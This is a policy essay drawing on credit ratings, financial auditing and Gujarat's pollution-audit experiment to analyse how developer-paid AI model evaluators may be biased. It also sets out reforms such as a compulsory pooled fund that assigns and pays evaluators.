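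The bias in ordinary corporate ratings is also modest, at a fifth of a category or a third of a notch. Agencies that cared only about fees could inflate ratings much more. Concern for their reputation probably limits the bias without eliminating it. In Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro's model, that limit depends on how likely inflated ratings are to be exposed. This fits Xia's finding that S&P's ratings improved once investors could compare them with those from Egan-Jones.

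### Attempts at reform

After the financial crisis, Senator Al Franken proposed that a board should choose the agency for each new structured product. HousingWire's *Dodd Bill Amendment Will Assign Credit Rating Agencies Deals* describes the aim as stopping issuers from "shopping around" for the highest rating. Issuers could still have paid for the rating but could not have rewarded a lenient agency with the next job. The Senate passed the amendment in May 2010.

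Congress weakened the Franken amendment in the final law. Section 939F of the Dodd-Frank Act required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, to study an assignment system. The SEC then had to introduce one unless it decided that an alternative would serve the public better, according to Chapman and Cutler's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)*.

In its December 2012 report, the SEC considered three options, according to the law firm Orrick: an assignment system, changes to an existing programme under which issuers share their data with agencies they haven't hired, and other ways of paying agencies. The SEC recommended a roundtable, which it held in May 2013, but never introduced the assignment system. Critics had argued that investors might treat an assigned rating as government-approved, and that agencies with guaranteed work would have less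 reason to improve. Shortly before the pandemic, two SEC advisory committees were still examining how agencies earn their money, according to the Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020).

Congress was even more cautious about consulting by rating agencies. In *Section 939H* of the Act, reproduced by the University of Cincinnati College of Law, Congress only gives its opinion that the SEC should prevent improper conflicts of interest from this work. The SEC does forbid agencies to rate products they helped design.

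The European Union regulated fees directly in 2013. Agencies must base their fees on actual costs, may not charge similar clients different prices without good reason, and may not let a fee depend on the rating. They must also report what each client paid to the European Securities and Markets Authority. These rules make it harder for an issuer to reward an agency for a single high rating, but the issuer can still hire a competitor to rate its next bond.

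The EU also introduced rotation, which makes an issuer change agencies after a fixed period so that an agency has less reason to protect a long relationship. The European Commission had proposed this for issuer-paid ratings generally, but the final rule covers only re-securitisations, which are bundles made from parts of other bundles of loans. It generally limits an agency to four years with the same originator, and small agencies are exempt. Few companies have sold re-securitisations since the crisis, so the rule has had little effect on the market and offers little evidence about whether rotation works.

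After several top-rated Chinese companies defaulted, China's rating agencies are piloting a partial return to the investor-pays model, in which investors pay for full reports while summaries remain free (Caixin Global, *China’s Scandal-Hit Credit Ratings Industry Seeks a New Beginning*, 2025). Some earlier evidence from China suggests that a different payer can help. *Asymmetric trading responses to credit rating announcements from issuer- versus investor-paid rating agencies* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2023) cites a study which found that nine established agencies inflated their ratings less after China Bond Rating, a partly investor-paid agency, began work in 2010.

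### Why AI evaluators may be under more pressure

S&P has so many clients that losing a typical one would barely reduce its revenue. Nguyen and colleagues' data include 1,432 companies that S&P rated. If they all paid the same, losing one would cost S&P less than 0.1% of its revenue from them. An AI evaluator with three clients that paid equally would lose a third of its client revenue if one left.

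Buyers also can't check evaluators' work against anything like a record of defaults. The OECD points out that even the quality of credit ratings can be judged only across a large number of borrowers, by comparing expected and actual default rates. Baghai and Becker had 18,707 observations for this purpose, of which 706 were followed by a default within a year. Developers release far fewer frontier models, and there is no agreed event that would prove an evaluation wrong.

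Models also change quickly. An agency may rate a bond 10 or 20 years before it matures, but investors keep watching the same borrower. A developer may replace a model within months, before anyone discovers a flaw that the evaluator missed, and few people will then investigate the old model.

Reputation could work better for some AI evaluations than for others. If an evaluator says a public model's safeguards are strong, thousands of users can try to break them on the day of release. Outsiders cannot test a claim about how a model behaves when the developer uses it internally. The pressure to please developers is therefore most worrying in embedded assessments.

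### Testing paid AI evaluations for bias

The most direct test would copy Jiang and colleagues' comparison of two agencies rating the same bond. An evaluator paid by the developer and one that isn't would test the same version of a model, with the same access and the same amount of time. Accenture and METR both evaluate Anthropic's models, but METR has more access, so any difference in their findings wouldn't necessarily come from payment.

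Comparing ratings paid for by companies with ratings paid for by investors can reveal bias only if both measure the same thing. *The Design and Business Models of Financial Ratings* argues that investors pay for ratings that reveal a company's underlying value, while companies pay for ratings that also reflect how hard their managers work. Developers may likewise pay for tests of problems their staff can fix. An evaluator they paid might then find fewer catastrophic risks because it was testing for other problems, even if the payment did not bias its results.

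Researchers would need many such comparisons. Suppose developer-paid evaluators report a serious problem in 10% of models and other evaluators do so in 20%. Researchers would need about 200 evaluations of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. The 75 system cards in the ICML study cite only about 166 outside evaluations altogether. Researchers would need fewer evaluations if both kinds of evaluator tested every model. If both found the same problem in 8% of models, about 110 models would be enough.

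Herpfer and Maturana's method might work with fewer evaluators. Developers' safety frameworks contain thresholds that trigger expensive safeguards, much as Disney's loan contained ratings that triggered higher interest. If paid evaluators placed models just below a threshold unusually often, and did so more often when the safeguards were more expensive, payment would be a likely reason. Researchers would need the evaluators' underlying scores as well as their conclusions.

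A difference between evaluators would still not show which of them was right. Planted faults would show this, as long as they resembled real ones. Later incidents could also show it, though probably only after many years.

All these tests depend on records that developers and evaluators don't have to publish. Researchers would need a list, made before the results came in, of every evaluation a developer commissioned. Otherwise they would see only the ones it chose to release. They would also need to know about fees, free tokens and consulting contracts. Baghai and Becker could study payments to rating agencies because Indian law required their disclosure. The strongest evidence would come from assigning evaluators and payment methods at random, as researchers did with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

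## Can one firm sell both advice and assurance? Evidence from financial auditing

Financial auditors check whether a company's accounts give a fair picture of its finances. The company pays for the audit, much as a bond issuer pays for a rating, and the accounting firm may also hope to sell the company tax advice or a computer system. A consultancy that evaluates an AI developer's models while helping other businesses use them has a similar conflict. But most rules on the other services auditors sell would do little about this conflict, because they cover only what a firm sells to the company it audits.

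Selling advice to an audit client could make the audit better or worse. *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) cites the economist Linda DeAngelo's 1981 definition of audit quality as the market's estimate of the chance that an auditor will both discover a problem and report it. A firm that also consults for a client may learn how the client's business works, which makes it more likely to discover problems, but it also has more income to lose by reporting them. If consulting raised the chance of discovery from 70% to 80%, the audit would still get worse if the chance of reporting fell by more than an eighth.

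### Why auditors may bid below cost

Auditing a new client is expensive in the first year because the auditor's staff have to learn how the business works. DeAngelo reasoned that this gives the current auditor an advantage over any replacement, so auditors will compete hard for new clients.

Suppose the first audit costs 120 and each of two later audits costs 80. A replacement hired for the last two years would spend 120 and then 80, an average of 100 a year, so the current auditor can charge 100 for each later audit without losing the client. Those two audits bring a total profit of 40. Bidders can foresee that profit, so competition pushes the first fee down to 80, 40 below cost.

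| Audit | Cost | Fee | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 120 | 80 | −40 |
| Second | 80 | 100 | 20 |
| Third | 80 | 100 | 20 |
| Total | 280 | 280 | 0 |

DeAngelo argued that an auditor's dependence on a client comes from the profits it expects in later years, not from a low first fee. Regulators have often worried that the auditor will go easy on the client to win back its first-year loss. But by the second year, the auditor has lost that 40 whatever it does next. It can still lose the 40 in later profits, and it would want to protect them just as much if it had charged the full price at the start. Requiring a first fee of 120 would give the auditor 40 more without reducing its dependence on the client.

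Making auditors easier to replace would do more. If the first audit cost only 90, a replacement's average cost would be 85, and the current auditor could earn only 5 a year in profit. Competition would again push the first fee down to 80, but the auditor would have 10 to lose instead of 40. For AI, the equivalent would be standard documentation and access arrangements that a new evaluator could use from its first day.

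A minimum fee might still help, because a badly paid evaluator may do less testing. NASBA (2011), the association of American state accountancy boards, began by studying the ethics of very low audit fees, but widened the study after state boards pointed out that very large and profitable fees can also threaten independence.

DeAngelo expected bigger audit firms to be more independent, because a firm caught favoring one client could lose the others. Suppose all of a firm's clients are equally profitable, and it would lose one client by reporting honestly but all of them if it were caught reporting dishonestly. A firm with 100 clients does better by being honest if the chance of being caught is above 1%. An AI evaluator might have three clients, in which case the chance would have to be above a third.

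Simunic and Stein thought the theory was too mechanical. Nobody had shown that audits become much cheaper after the first year, and DeAngelo said little about why some companies want a more credible audit than others.

### Whether new clients get a discount

Most research seemed to confirm that new clients pay less. *Are audit fees discounted in initial year audit engagements?* (Barua, Lennox and Raghunandan, 2019) surveyed 34 studies published between 2011 and 2018, and 27 of them found significantly lower fees in the year a company changed auditor. But American companies have to disclose only the new auditor's fee for that year, and the old auditor has usually done part of the year's work. The new auditor's fee then looks low because it covers less than a full year.

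Barua and colleagues examined 46,970 annual observations of companies from 2004 to 2015, including 3,102 first-year audits. After correcting for part-year work, they found that companies paid more in the year they changed auditor. Some companies may still have received discounts, but the researchers found no sign that these companies got worse audits.

These results undermine the claim that auditors usually charge new clients less. They don't rule out a first-year loss, because the first audit may also cost more. In the example, a first fee of 105 would be higher than the later fees but still 15 below cost. Conversely, a discounted fee can still cover the cost of the work, as *What does an audit really cost?* points out.

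Smaller accounting firms have complained about low bids. Jeremy Newman, who ran the British firm BDO Stoy Hayward, described competing with a company's auditors for a due diligence job, an investigation of a business before a deal. The auditors' first price was three times BDO's highest quote. They kept the job by cutting their price by more than 60%, to about 10% above BDO's quote. Accountancy Age's *Competition* reports the episode but says documented cases are rare. The auditors may have been trying to keep a competitor out, or their first price may have been too high.

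A firm can also sell audits at a loss to win consulting work. The CFO's *Accounting* suggests that low bids would become less common if clients stopped giving their auditors an advantage when competing for other work. This kind of subsidy matters more for AI than DeAngelo's first-year discount does, because a large consultancy could lose money on evaluations every year and earn it back on other services.

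### Enron and Arthur Andersen

By the 1990s, the largest accounting firms earned more from other services than from audits. *An Economic Analysis of Auditor Independence* (Antle, Griffin and colleagues, 1997) put the six largest firms' 1996 revenue at over $6 billion from audits and over $9 billion from everything else. About $1 billion came from consulting for audit clients with publicly traded shares or bonds.

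Antle and colleagues found no evidence that selling other services to audit clients threatened auditors' independence. Of 610 legal claims against the six firms, at most three alleged that other services had compromised an audit. They also thought one firm could probably do both jobs more cheaply than two, though they had no estimate of the saving. They wrote the paper for the accountants' professional body, whose members had an interest in the answer. The small number of claims is also weak evidence, because companies did not have to disclose consulting fees at the time and investors could hardly sue over payments they didn't know about.

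In 2000, the SEC tried to separate auditing from most consulting. It failed mainly because it lacked evidence of harm, according to the Cato Institute, a think tank that favors free markets. The SEC's final rule, *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements*, instead made companies disclose what they paid their auditors for each kind of work.

Enron, a Texas energy company, soon disclosed that for 2000 it had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. In February 2001, Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. They talked about the conflicts of interest of Enron's chief financial officer, who ran partnerships that traded with the company, and decided to keep the client. According to Fox News (2015), they estimated that Enron's fees could reach $100 million a year and thought they could manage the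 risks. The following month, after Enron complained about Carl Bass, an Andersen accounting specialist who had objected to some of its methods, Andersen stopped him from advising on the company.

Enron, which had kept billions of dollars of debt out of its accounts, went bankrupt that December. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice over the destruction of Enron documents, and the firm gave up its licences to practise in 2002. The Supreme Court later overturned the conviction, but Andersen never recovered, as The Washington Times' *Arthur Andersen* recounts.

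The case doesn't prove that consulting corrupted the audit, because even without the $27 million in consulting fees, Andersen would still have had a $25 million audit fee to lose. It does show that the fear of losing every client isn't always enough to keep a large firm honest. Enron paid well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue but mattered far more to the Houston partners who ran the audit. Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, found the same contrast across the industry. Measured by the sales of the companies audited, no client accounted for even 0.2% of a large firm's business, but the average client accounted for about 8% of its local office's.

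Andersen had already separated from its original consulting arm, which left in 2000 after a long dispute and took the name Accenture. By then Andersen had built a second consulting business, whose clients included Enron.

### The rules that followed

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002 with only three votes against it. The Act bans auditors from selling certain services to companies they audit, including bookkeeping, financial computer systems, valuations, internal audits and legal advice. A committee of the company's independent directors must approve any other service, and that committee, rather than the managers, chooses the auditor.

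The European Union bans a similar list of services and caps fees for the rest. For listed companies, banks and insurers, an auditor's fees for other work may not exceed 70% of the average audit fee over the previous three years. A company whose audits have averaged €10 million can buy up to €7 million of other services from its auditor.

The international ethics code for accountants limits reliance on a single client. If a listed company provides more than 15% of an audit firm's total fees for two years in a row, an outside accountant must review the audit. After five such years, the firm normally has to resign. The code also bars a firm from letting its other sales to a client influence the audit fee, which directly addresses loss leaders.

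After several corporate failures, Britain went further and asked its four largest accounting firms to run their audit practices almost as separate businesses. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), Britain's audit regulator, sets out the principles in *Operational Separation* (2024). There should be no "material, structural cross subsidy" between auditing and the rest of the firm, in either direction. The two sides must charge each other market prices, and audits must bring in at least 75% of the audit practice's revenue. Audit partners can't be rewarded for passing sales to colleagues, and a board with a majority of independent members oversees the practice.

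The FRC enforces this mostly through disclosure. Each firm prepares separate accounts for its audit practice, and the FRC publishes a yearly assessment. If a large cross-subsidy persists, the firm has to agree a plan to remove it. The firms accepted these terms voluntarily, and in 2024 the FRC was still seeking legal powers to impose them.

### Whether consulting fees weaken audits

Before companies disclosed fees, researchers had to estimate which clients mattered most to an auditor. Reynolds and Francis compared the sales of 6,747 American companies with those of other clients of the same local audit office. Among 2,439 companies in financial difficulty, auditors had warned that 224 might not survive another year, and they were more likely to issue this warning about their office's larger clients. Larger clients also had less freedom to adjust their profits.

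Francis sent these results to the SEC during the 2000 debate as evidence that auditors were tougher on important clients, probably because they feared lawsuits and bad publicity. But the study measured dependence by the logarithm of sales, which makes the largest clients look less dominant than they are. It also didn't measure consulting fees.

Once the SEC's disclosure rule took effect, Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson (2002) could use actual fees from about 3,000 American companies. They looked at accruals, the part of reported profit based not on cash received but on managers' estimates, such as how many customers won't pay. Companies that bought relatively more non-audit services had larger unexplained accruals and more often just met or narrowly beat analysts' forecasts. Both are possible signs that managers were manipulating profits. Share prices also fell slightly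 when companies disclosed high non-audit fees.

Hollis Ashbaugh, Ryan LaFond and Brian Mayhew (2003) studied a similar number of companies over the same period and reached a different conclusion. They adjusted accruals for company performance, because unusually good or bad years can produce large accruals without any manipulation. After this adjustment, fees were linked only to accruals that reduced profits, which isn't what one would expect if auditors were helping managers exaggerate profits. They also found no link between fees and meeting analysts' forecasts.

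Later work mostly found that any harm was limited to some clients or services. David Larcker and Scott Richardson (2004) reproduced the link between relative non-audit fees and accruals, but found that it came from only about 8.5% of their sample. William Kinney, Zoe-Vonna Palmrose and Susan Scholz (2004) studied companies that later had to correct their accounts, since a correction is better evidence of a bad audit than large accruals are. They found no consistent link between corrections and fees for designing financial systems or doing internal audits, two services that Congress had banned. Companies that bought more tax services had fewer corrections, perhaps because the auditor learned something useful from the tax work. Companies that paid more for unspecified services had more corrections.

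None of these researchers could assign consulting contracts at random. A company with complicated finances may need more advice and also be harder to audit, so fees and errors could be linked even if auditors showed no favoritism. Well-run companies may also buy more advice and make fewer errors, which would hide real harm from the consulting.

Current fees may also be the wrong thing to measure. Monika Causholli, Dennis Chambers and Jeff Payne (2014) found evidence that, before Sarbanes-Oxley, auditors were more lenient with clients that might buy more services later. They found much less evidence of this afterwards. Andersen's $100 million estimate for Enron was also a forecast. Disclosing what an AI developer pays a consultancy today would leave out the contracts the consultancy hopes to win.

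### What separation changed

Three of the other large firms gave up their consulting businesses at about the same time as Andersen. Ernst & Young sold its business to Cap Gemini, PwC sold its business to IBM, and KPMG listed its business on the stock market. All three later built new consulting businesses, so a one-time split did not stop them from combining consulting and auditing again.

Britain's version is more permanent but too recent to judge. The four firms completed the separation by late 2024, according to CPIA, a British centre for audit policy. Even if British audits have improved since, the separation may not be the reason, because American audits improved without one. US inspectors found serious deficiencies in 26% of the Big Four audits they examined in 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025 (Flook, 2026, *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*).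 The 2025 rates for the next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, were 34% and 33%. That fits DeAngelo's view that larger firms do better audits, though larger firms can also spend more on quality control.

The effect on prices is just as hard to isolate. American audit fees rose after 2002, but Sarbanes-Oxley also required auditors to do more work on companies' internal controls. A British firm that stopped subsidising its audits might charge more for them, cut costs or accept a lower profit.

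The number of large audit firms fell for other reasons. Mergers reduced it from eight to six in 1989 and to five in 1998, and Andersen's collapse left four. *Audit Market Competition and Audit Quality* cites a 2003 US government report that found only limited, inconclusive evidence on how this decline affected audits. Limits on consulting do make the small number of firms more of a problem, because a company that uses one large firm as its auditor, a second as a consultant and a third for internal audits has only one left if it wants to change auditor.

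Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small auditors stopped auditing publicly traded American companies after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act introduced inspections by a new regulator. The firms that left were generally worse than those that stayed. Similar oversight of AI evaluators might also remove the weakest ones, but there are far fewer evaluators to lose.

### Which rules would bind an AI consultancy

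Suppose a consultancy with $70 billion in annual revenue earns $50 million from a developer for evaluating its models. It earns another $500 million from banks, hospitals and governments for helping them use those models, and it sells some of these projects jointly with the developer. No law applies the auditing rules to this work, but we can infer how they would apply.

| Rule | How it would apply | Would it bind? |
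|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley bans | They cover services sold to the developer, not to banks and hospitals | No |
| EU cap of 70% | The consultancy could sell the developer $35 million of other services; the $500 million doesn't count | No |
| International limit of 15% | The developer provides less than 0.1% of the consultancy's revenue | No |
| UK operational separation | Evaluators would need separate accounts, market prices and pay unrelated to deployment sales | Partly |
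| SEC rule on business relationships | An assessor may not be the business partner of the company it assesses | Yes |

The 15% limit would instead constrain specialist evaluators. An evaluator that earned its income equally from six developers would get 16.7% from each, so it would exceed the limit even if it worked for every company in the White House Accord. To comply, it would also need income from deployers or donors. A rule copied unchanged from auditing could therefore shift work from specialists to the large consultancies.

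Separation on the British model would change more. The consultancy could not pay its evaluators for deployment sales or run the evaluation unit at a permanent loss to win other business. The FRC allows for investment in audit quality, so a similar regulator might accept early losses while the unit built capacity. Accenture's evaluators, who belong to its specialist AI business, might also have to move to a unit that earned most of its revenue from evaluations. But the firm's senior managers would still have the same deployment income to protect.

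The SEC's rule on business relationships comes closest to the real conflict. It bars an auditor from having a direct business relationship with a company it audits, except as an ordinary customer or a provider of professional services. Ernst & Young broke this rule in the 1990s while auditing PeopleSoft, a business-software company. Its consultants earned large fees for installing PeopleSoft's products at other companies, and the two firms promoted their work together. In 2004 an SEC judge barred Ernst & Young from taking on new publicly traded audit clients for six months because of this relationship, although the case did not concern errors in PeopleSoft's accounts.

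By that standard, the consultancy could use the developer's models internally but could not sell them jointly with the developer while evaluating them. It might still be able to install the models for banks if it had no partnership with the developer. A rule for AI evaluators would have to cover that income too, for example by requiring evaluators to disclose all revenue that depends on the developer's products, whoever pays it.

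The SEC relaxed parts of its auditor independence rules in 2020 but kept the direct ban on partnerships with audit clients. Among other changes, it narrowed which of a client's shareholders count under the rule on business relationships, according to Mondaq's *SEC Updates Auditor Independence Framework*. Two of the five commissioners objected that "the dial for auditor independence is turning in only one direction", as Thomson Reuters' *SEC Relaxes Auditor Independence Rules* reports.

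### What accounting firms sell as AI assurance

The large accounting firms now want to check AI as well as accounts. Kissin (2025) reports in *Big Four firms race to develop audits for AI products* that Deloitte, EY and PwC were preparing AI assurance services in June 2025, and hoped to repeat the profits they had made from checking companies' environmental and social data. KPMG announced its own services that September, including ways to monitor how AI agents behave (Bramwell, 2025, *KPMG Boosts AI Trust Services with New AI Assurance Offerings*).

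Most of this work is for deployers. Umesh (2026) reports in *Deloitte rolls out new AI controls and assurance offering for enterprise use* that Deloitte's expanded service, launched in August 2026, combines advice and assurance. It helps organisations set up rules and controls for their AI and also assesses what the AI does. A firm that designs a bank's controls and then assesses them is partly checking its own work. Sarbanes-Oxley bans several services for this reason, but only to protect audits of accounts.

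Accounting firms also sell reviews that don't include a formal opinion. According to AB magazine's *Audit's not-so-secret agents*, they are starting with diagnostics and governance reviews and expect to later offer attestation, a formal opinion that outsiders can rely on. The difference matters because accountants' ethics rules require independence for a formal assurance opinion but not for ordinary advice. Germany already has a professional standard for auditing AI systems, and about 60% of its audit firms have an AI competence centre.

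In Britain, a large accounting firm could do some AI evaluations inside its separated audit practice. The FRC allows the practice to do other assurance work if the work follows a recognised standard and the findings are for a third party, such as a regulator. A developer could pay for an evaluation meant for the government, and the evaluators would have some protection from the influence of the firm's consultants.

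Accounting firms employ few of the specialists who test frontier models, but they have well-known names. Simunic and Stein describe companies leaving a competent local accountant for a famous national firm when they first sell shares to the public. Investors can't see how thorough an audit was, so they rely on the auditor's reputation. For the same reason, developers that need to reassure investors might choose a famous accounting firm over a small evaluator, even one that is better at finding dangerous capabilities.

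These firms are also becoming large users of the models. Deloitte, PwC and KPMG planned to have about 1.1 million staff in total using Claude by September 2026, while EY chose Microsoft's Copilot for more than 400,000, according to Rework (2026), a software company. All four also sell contracts to run clients' back offices, which could bring in a fifth of consulting revenue at some firms within a few years, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Four Firms Embrace AI to Revamp Corporate Service Offerings* (2026). A firm would not break the SEC's rule by being an ordinary customer of Anthropic. But if it found a serious flaw in Claude, it would have to explain to its clients why it still used Claude for their work.

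## Who could choose and pay evaluators instead of the developer

Evaluators might report different findings if someone other than the developer chose and paid them. The best evidence for this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where researchers changed how pollution auditors got their work and pay.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required heavily polluting factories to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, which visits three times a year to measure air and water pollution. The factory chose and paid the auditor. The rules were fairly strict on paper. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the state's pollution regulator could ban auditors that filed false reports.

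These safeguards did not work. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, compared auditors' readings with those of independent engineers. The auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% did. Factories paid an average of about $480 for an audit, but the tests for a typical textile plant cost around $800, so auditors probably skipped some tests and made up the results.

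The researchers and the regulator then tried a different system at 233 factories and left another 240 under the old one, choosing between them at random. They made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900, enough to cover the tests and a small profit.
3. Engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
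4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

Auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit under the old system and about 5% under the new one, a fall of 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so better auditors choosing to join the new system can't explain the fall.

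Factories under the new system also polluted less. Six months after the last audits, their emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of factories under the old system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports this as a 28% reduction. The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system account for part of the difference, and the estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the most extreme readings count for less.

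### Which change made the difference

The experiment can't show how much each of the four changes contributed, because every factory in the new system got all four. Testing every combination would have split the factories into 16 groups of about 30, too few for reliable results.

The changes also depend on one another. If a pool paid the fee but factories still chose their auditors, the factories could keep choosing lenient ones. If auditors were assigned at random but nobody back-checked their work, a factory could bribe whichever auditor it got. And an auditor who is paid $480 for testing that costs $800 has a reason to skip the tests, whoever assigns the work.

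Some separate evidence supports the bonuses. Reported pollution had been falling at factories under the new system, but it jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began. Something else could have changed at the same time. The researchers also found tentative signs that auditors became more accurate at factories under the old system that had recently been back-checked, perhaps because they realised that more back-checks might follow.

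Gujarat adopted only part of the package. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) reports that the state introduced random assignment and fixed fees in 2015 but still had no on-site back-checks by 2019. We therefore can't judge from the experiment how well Gujarat's current system works. Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered similar reforms but kept their existing rules, under which companies certify their own compliance. Neither state had an established group of outside auditors to reform.

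### What would carry over to AI

Gujarat limited how long an auditor could work for the same factory and could revoke auditors' licences, but neither measure kept auditors honest while factories chose and paid them. Licensing AI evaluators could fail in the same way if developers choose among them. The threat of losing a licence might work better if the regulator checked evaluators' work, which Gujarat's regulator seldom did.

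An AI evaluation is harder to double-check than a pollution reading. A second team could rerun a fifth of an evaluator's tests on the same version of a model and compare the scores. But two honest teams could agree on the scores and still disagree about whether the model is safe to release. Bonuses for matching the second team's conclusion might discourage evaluators from giving unusual opinions, so it would be safer to pay bonuses only for results that another team can reproduce.

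Random assignment also needs a large enough group of assessors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, but few organisations can evaluate frontier models, and a biosecurity specialist can't take over a test of hacking ability. If only three evaluators qualified for a job, a developer would get each one a third of the time on average, and could still hope to influence them with offers of other work.

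Access would remain the developer's strongest means of control. Even if a central pool paid METR, the developer would still decide whether METR could test an unreleased model. Kalkar and colleagues suggest letting an arbitrator settle disputes over access and letting evaluators report "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding, so that a developer can't get a passing result by withholding information.

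The findings must also have consequences. In the year before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the factories studied, so a bad report could cost a factory a lot of money. An accurate report on an AI model would do less good if nobody could delay the model's release.

### A compulsory pooled fund

Kalkar and colleagues propose a central fund to pay IVOs, the licensed private evaluators that several American bills and laws describe. A law would require developers to pay into the fund in advance, with higher fees for companies whose models need more testing. As the market grows, companies that use AI in their own products would contribute too.

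One public or private body would decide which evaluators qualify. A fund administrator within that body, but with its own board, would collect the fees, assign the work and pay the evaluators. Developers and evaluators would have no role in governing the administrator. A developer could object to an evaluator because of a documented conflict of interest or a lack of relevant skills, but couldn't ask for one it preferred.

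The administrator would divide the money among five accounts:

1. Core verification would pay for the evaluations themselves.
2. A protected reserve would pay for repeated tests and investigations of incidents, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto this work.
3. Grants for shared methods and new entrants would fund training, reusable tests and organisations trying to enter the market.
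4. Public reporting would combine findings from many evaluations for general readers.
5. Administration and oversight would cover security, appeals, financial audits and reviews of evaluators' performance.

The reserve could pay for repeat checks of AI evaluators' work, like Gujarat's back-checks of its pollution auditors. The grants could cover the cost of writing harder tests, which an evaluator otherwise has to recover from its customers.

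Unlike in Gujarat, evaluators would submit plans and prices. A committee would reject the technically inadequate plans, then compare the costs of the rest. It would pay for agreed milestones, such as completing data collection, and never pay more for a favorable result or for finding more faults.

Competitive bidding could bring back the undercutting the fund is meant to prevent, because a consultancy could still bid below cost and make up the loss on its work for banks. Kalkar and colleagues would ban evaluators from selling advice to the companies they assess, but this ban, like similar rules for auditors, wouldn't stop a consultancy from advising banks. A fixed fee like the one Gujarat used would remove the advantage of a low bid, but the administrator would have to estimate the cost of each job correctly.

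Critics could also object that evaluators would depend on one administrator instead of several developers. An evaluator that the administrator disliked might find no other work. Fixed terms for committee members, published rules and an appeals process would reduce this risk. Income from donors or deployers would also reduce it, because an evaluator with other income could survive losing the fund's work.

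### Precedents for separating the payer from the assessor

Each of the five precedents that Kalkar and colleagues discuss has some of the fund's features. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees American auditors, gets its funding from a compulsory levy on companies and brokers. The levy pays for inspections of auditors' work, but each company still hires and pays its own auditor. The Board is evidence that a government can make an industry pay for oversight, but not that a central body can successfully assign assessors.

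Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, can order a bank or other financial firm to undergo a review by an outside expert, known as a skilled person. The firm always pays, but the FCA can appoint the reviewer itself. A similar power over AI developers would be useful after an incident, but a regulator that used it only when something looked wrong would miss problems nobody suspected.

Meta's Oversight Board hears appeals against the company's decisions to remove or keep posts. Meta funds the Board through an irrevocable trust, into which it put $130 million to last six years, or about $22 million a year. The trust holds the members' contracts, and its trustees must agree before a contract ends early. But the Board depends on Meta for more money when the trust runs low, so its independence is weakest just before each new payment.

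The International Accord, which inspects clothing factories for safety, charges fashion brands on a sliding scale. Brands join voluntarily, so the ones with the most to hide can stay out. The Health Effects Institute, which studies the effects of air pollution, gets money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry. Separate committees, both independent of the funders, oversee its research and review the results.

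None of the five collects compulsory fees from an industry and uses them to assign assessors to the companies that paid. The developers' own proposals don't call for this either. OpenAI's 2026 proposal for federal rules would let developers hire their own auditors, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. Fathom, which campaigns for IVOs, considers this the weakest separation between developers and auditors among the three proposals it compares.

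### How much a small levy would raise

Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed a voluntary version of the fund in Tech Policy Press in July 2025. Leading AI companies would each contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, meaning spending on long-lasting assets such as data centres and the chips inside them. A company that invested $19 billion would pay $9.5 million a year, and one that invested $100 billion would pay $50 million.

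Those figures are already out of date. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects four companies' forecasts of their 2026 capital spending. Spending at those levels would produce the following contributions.

| Company | Forecast capital spending, 2026 | Contribution at 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | $110 million |
| Google | $195–205 billion | $98–103 million |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | $85 million |
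| Meta | $135–145 billion | $68–73 million |
| Total | $720–740 billion | $360–370 million |

*AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) reports that the four companies' spending has nearly tripled since 2024, so the same levy would have raised well under half as much that year. With a fifth company included, total spending could reach $828 billion, based on figures in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), and the levy would raise $414 million.

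These sums are too high in one respect, because the forecasts include spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. The sums also leave out Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the most important developers. Both rent much of their computing from other companies, so a levy on capital spending would largely miss them, while Amazon would pay the most. Charging developers for rented computing would reach them, but the fund would then have to avoid charging twice for the same data centre, once when Amazon builds it and again when Anthropic rents it.

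Half of the $360 million would pay for a lot of testing. Kalkar and colleagues report that leading developers release a model about every two months. If six developers each released six models a year, a thorough outside test of each cost $4 million, and the fund repeated a fifth of the tests at full price, the total would be about $173 million a year. The fund would probably run short of qualified people before it ran short of money, so it would need to start small and spend heavily on training.

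Income from a levy on investment would also rise and fall with the industry. If capital spending halved after a market crash, the fund's income would halve too, although the models already in use would be just as risky. The fund could save part of its income in good years to cover the shortfall.

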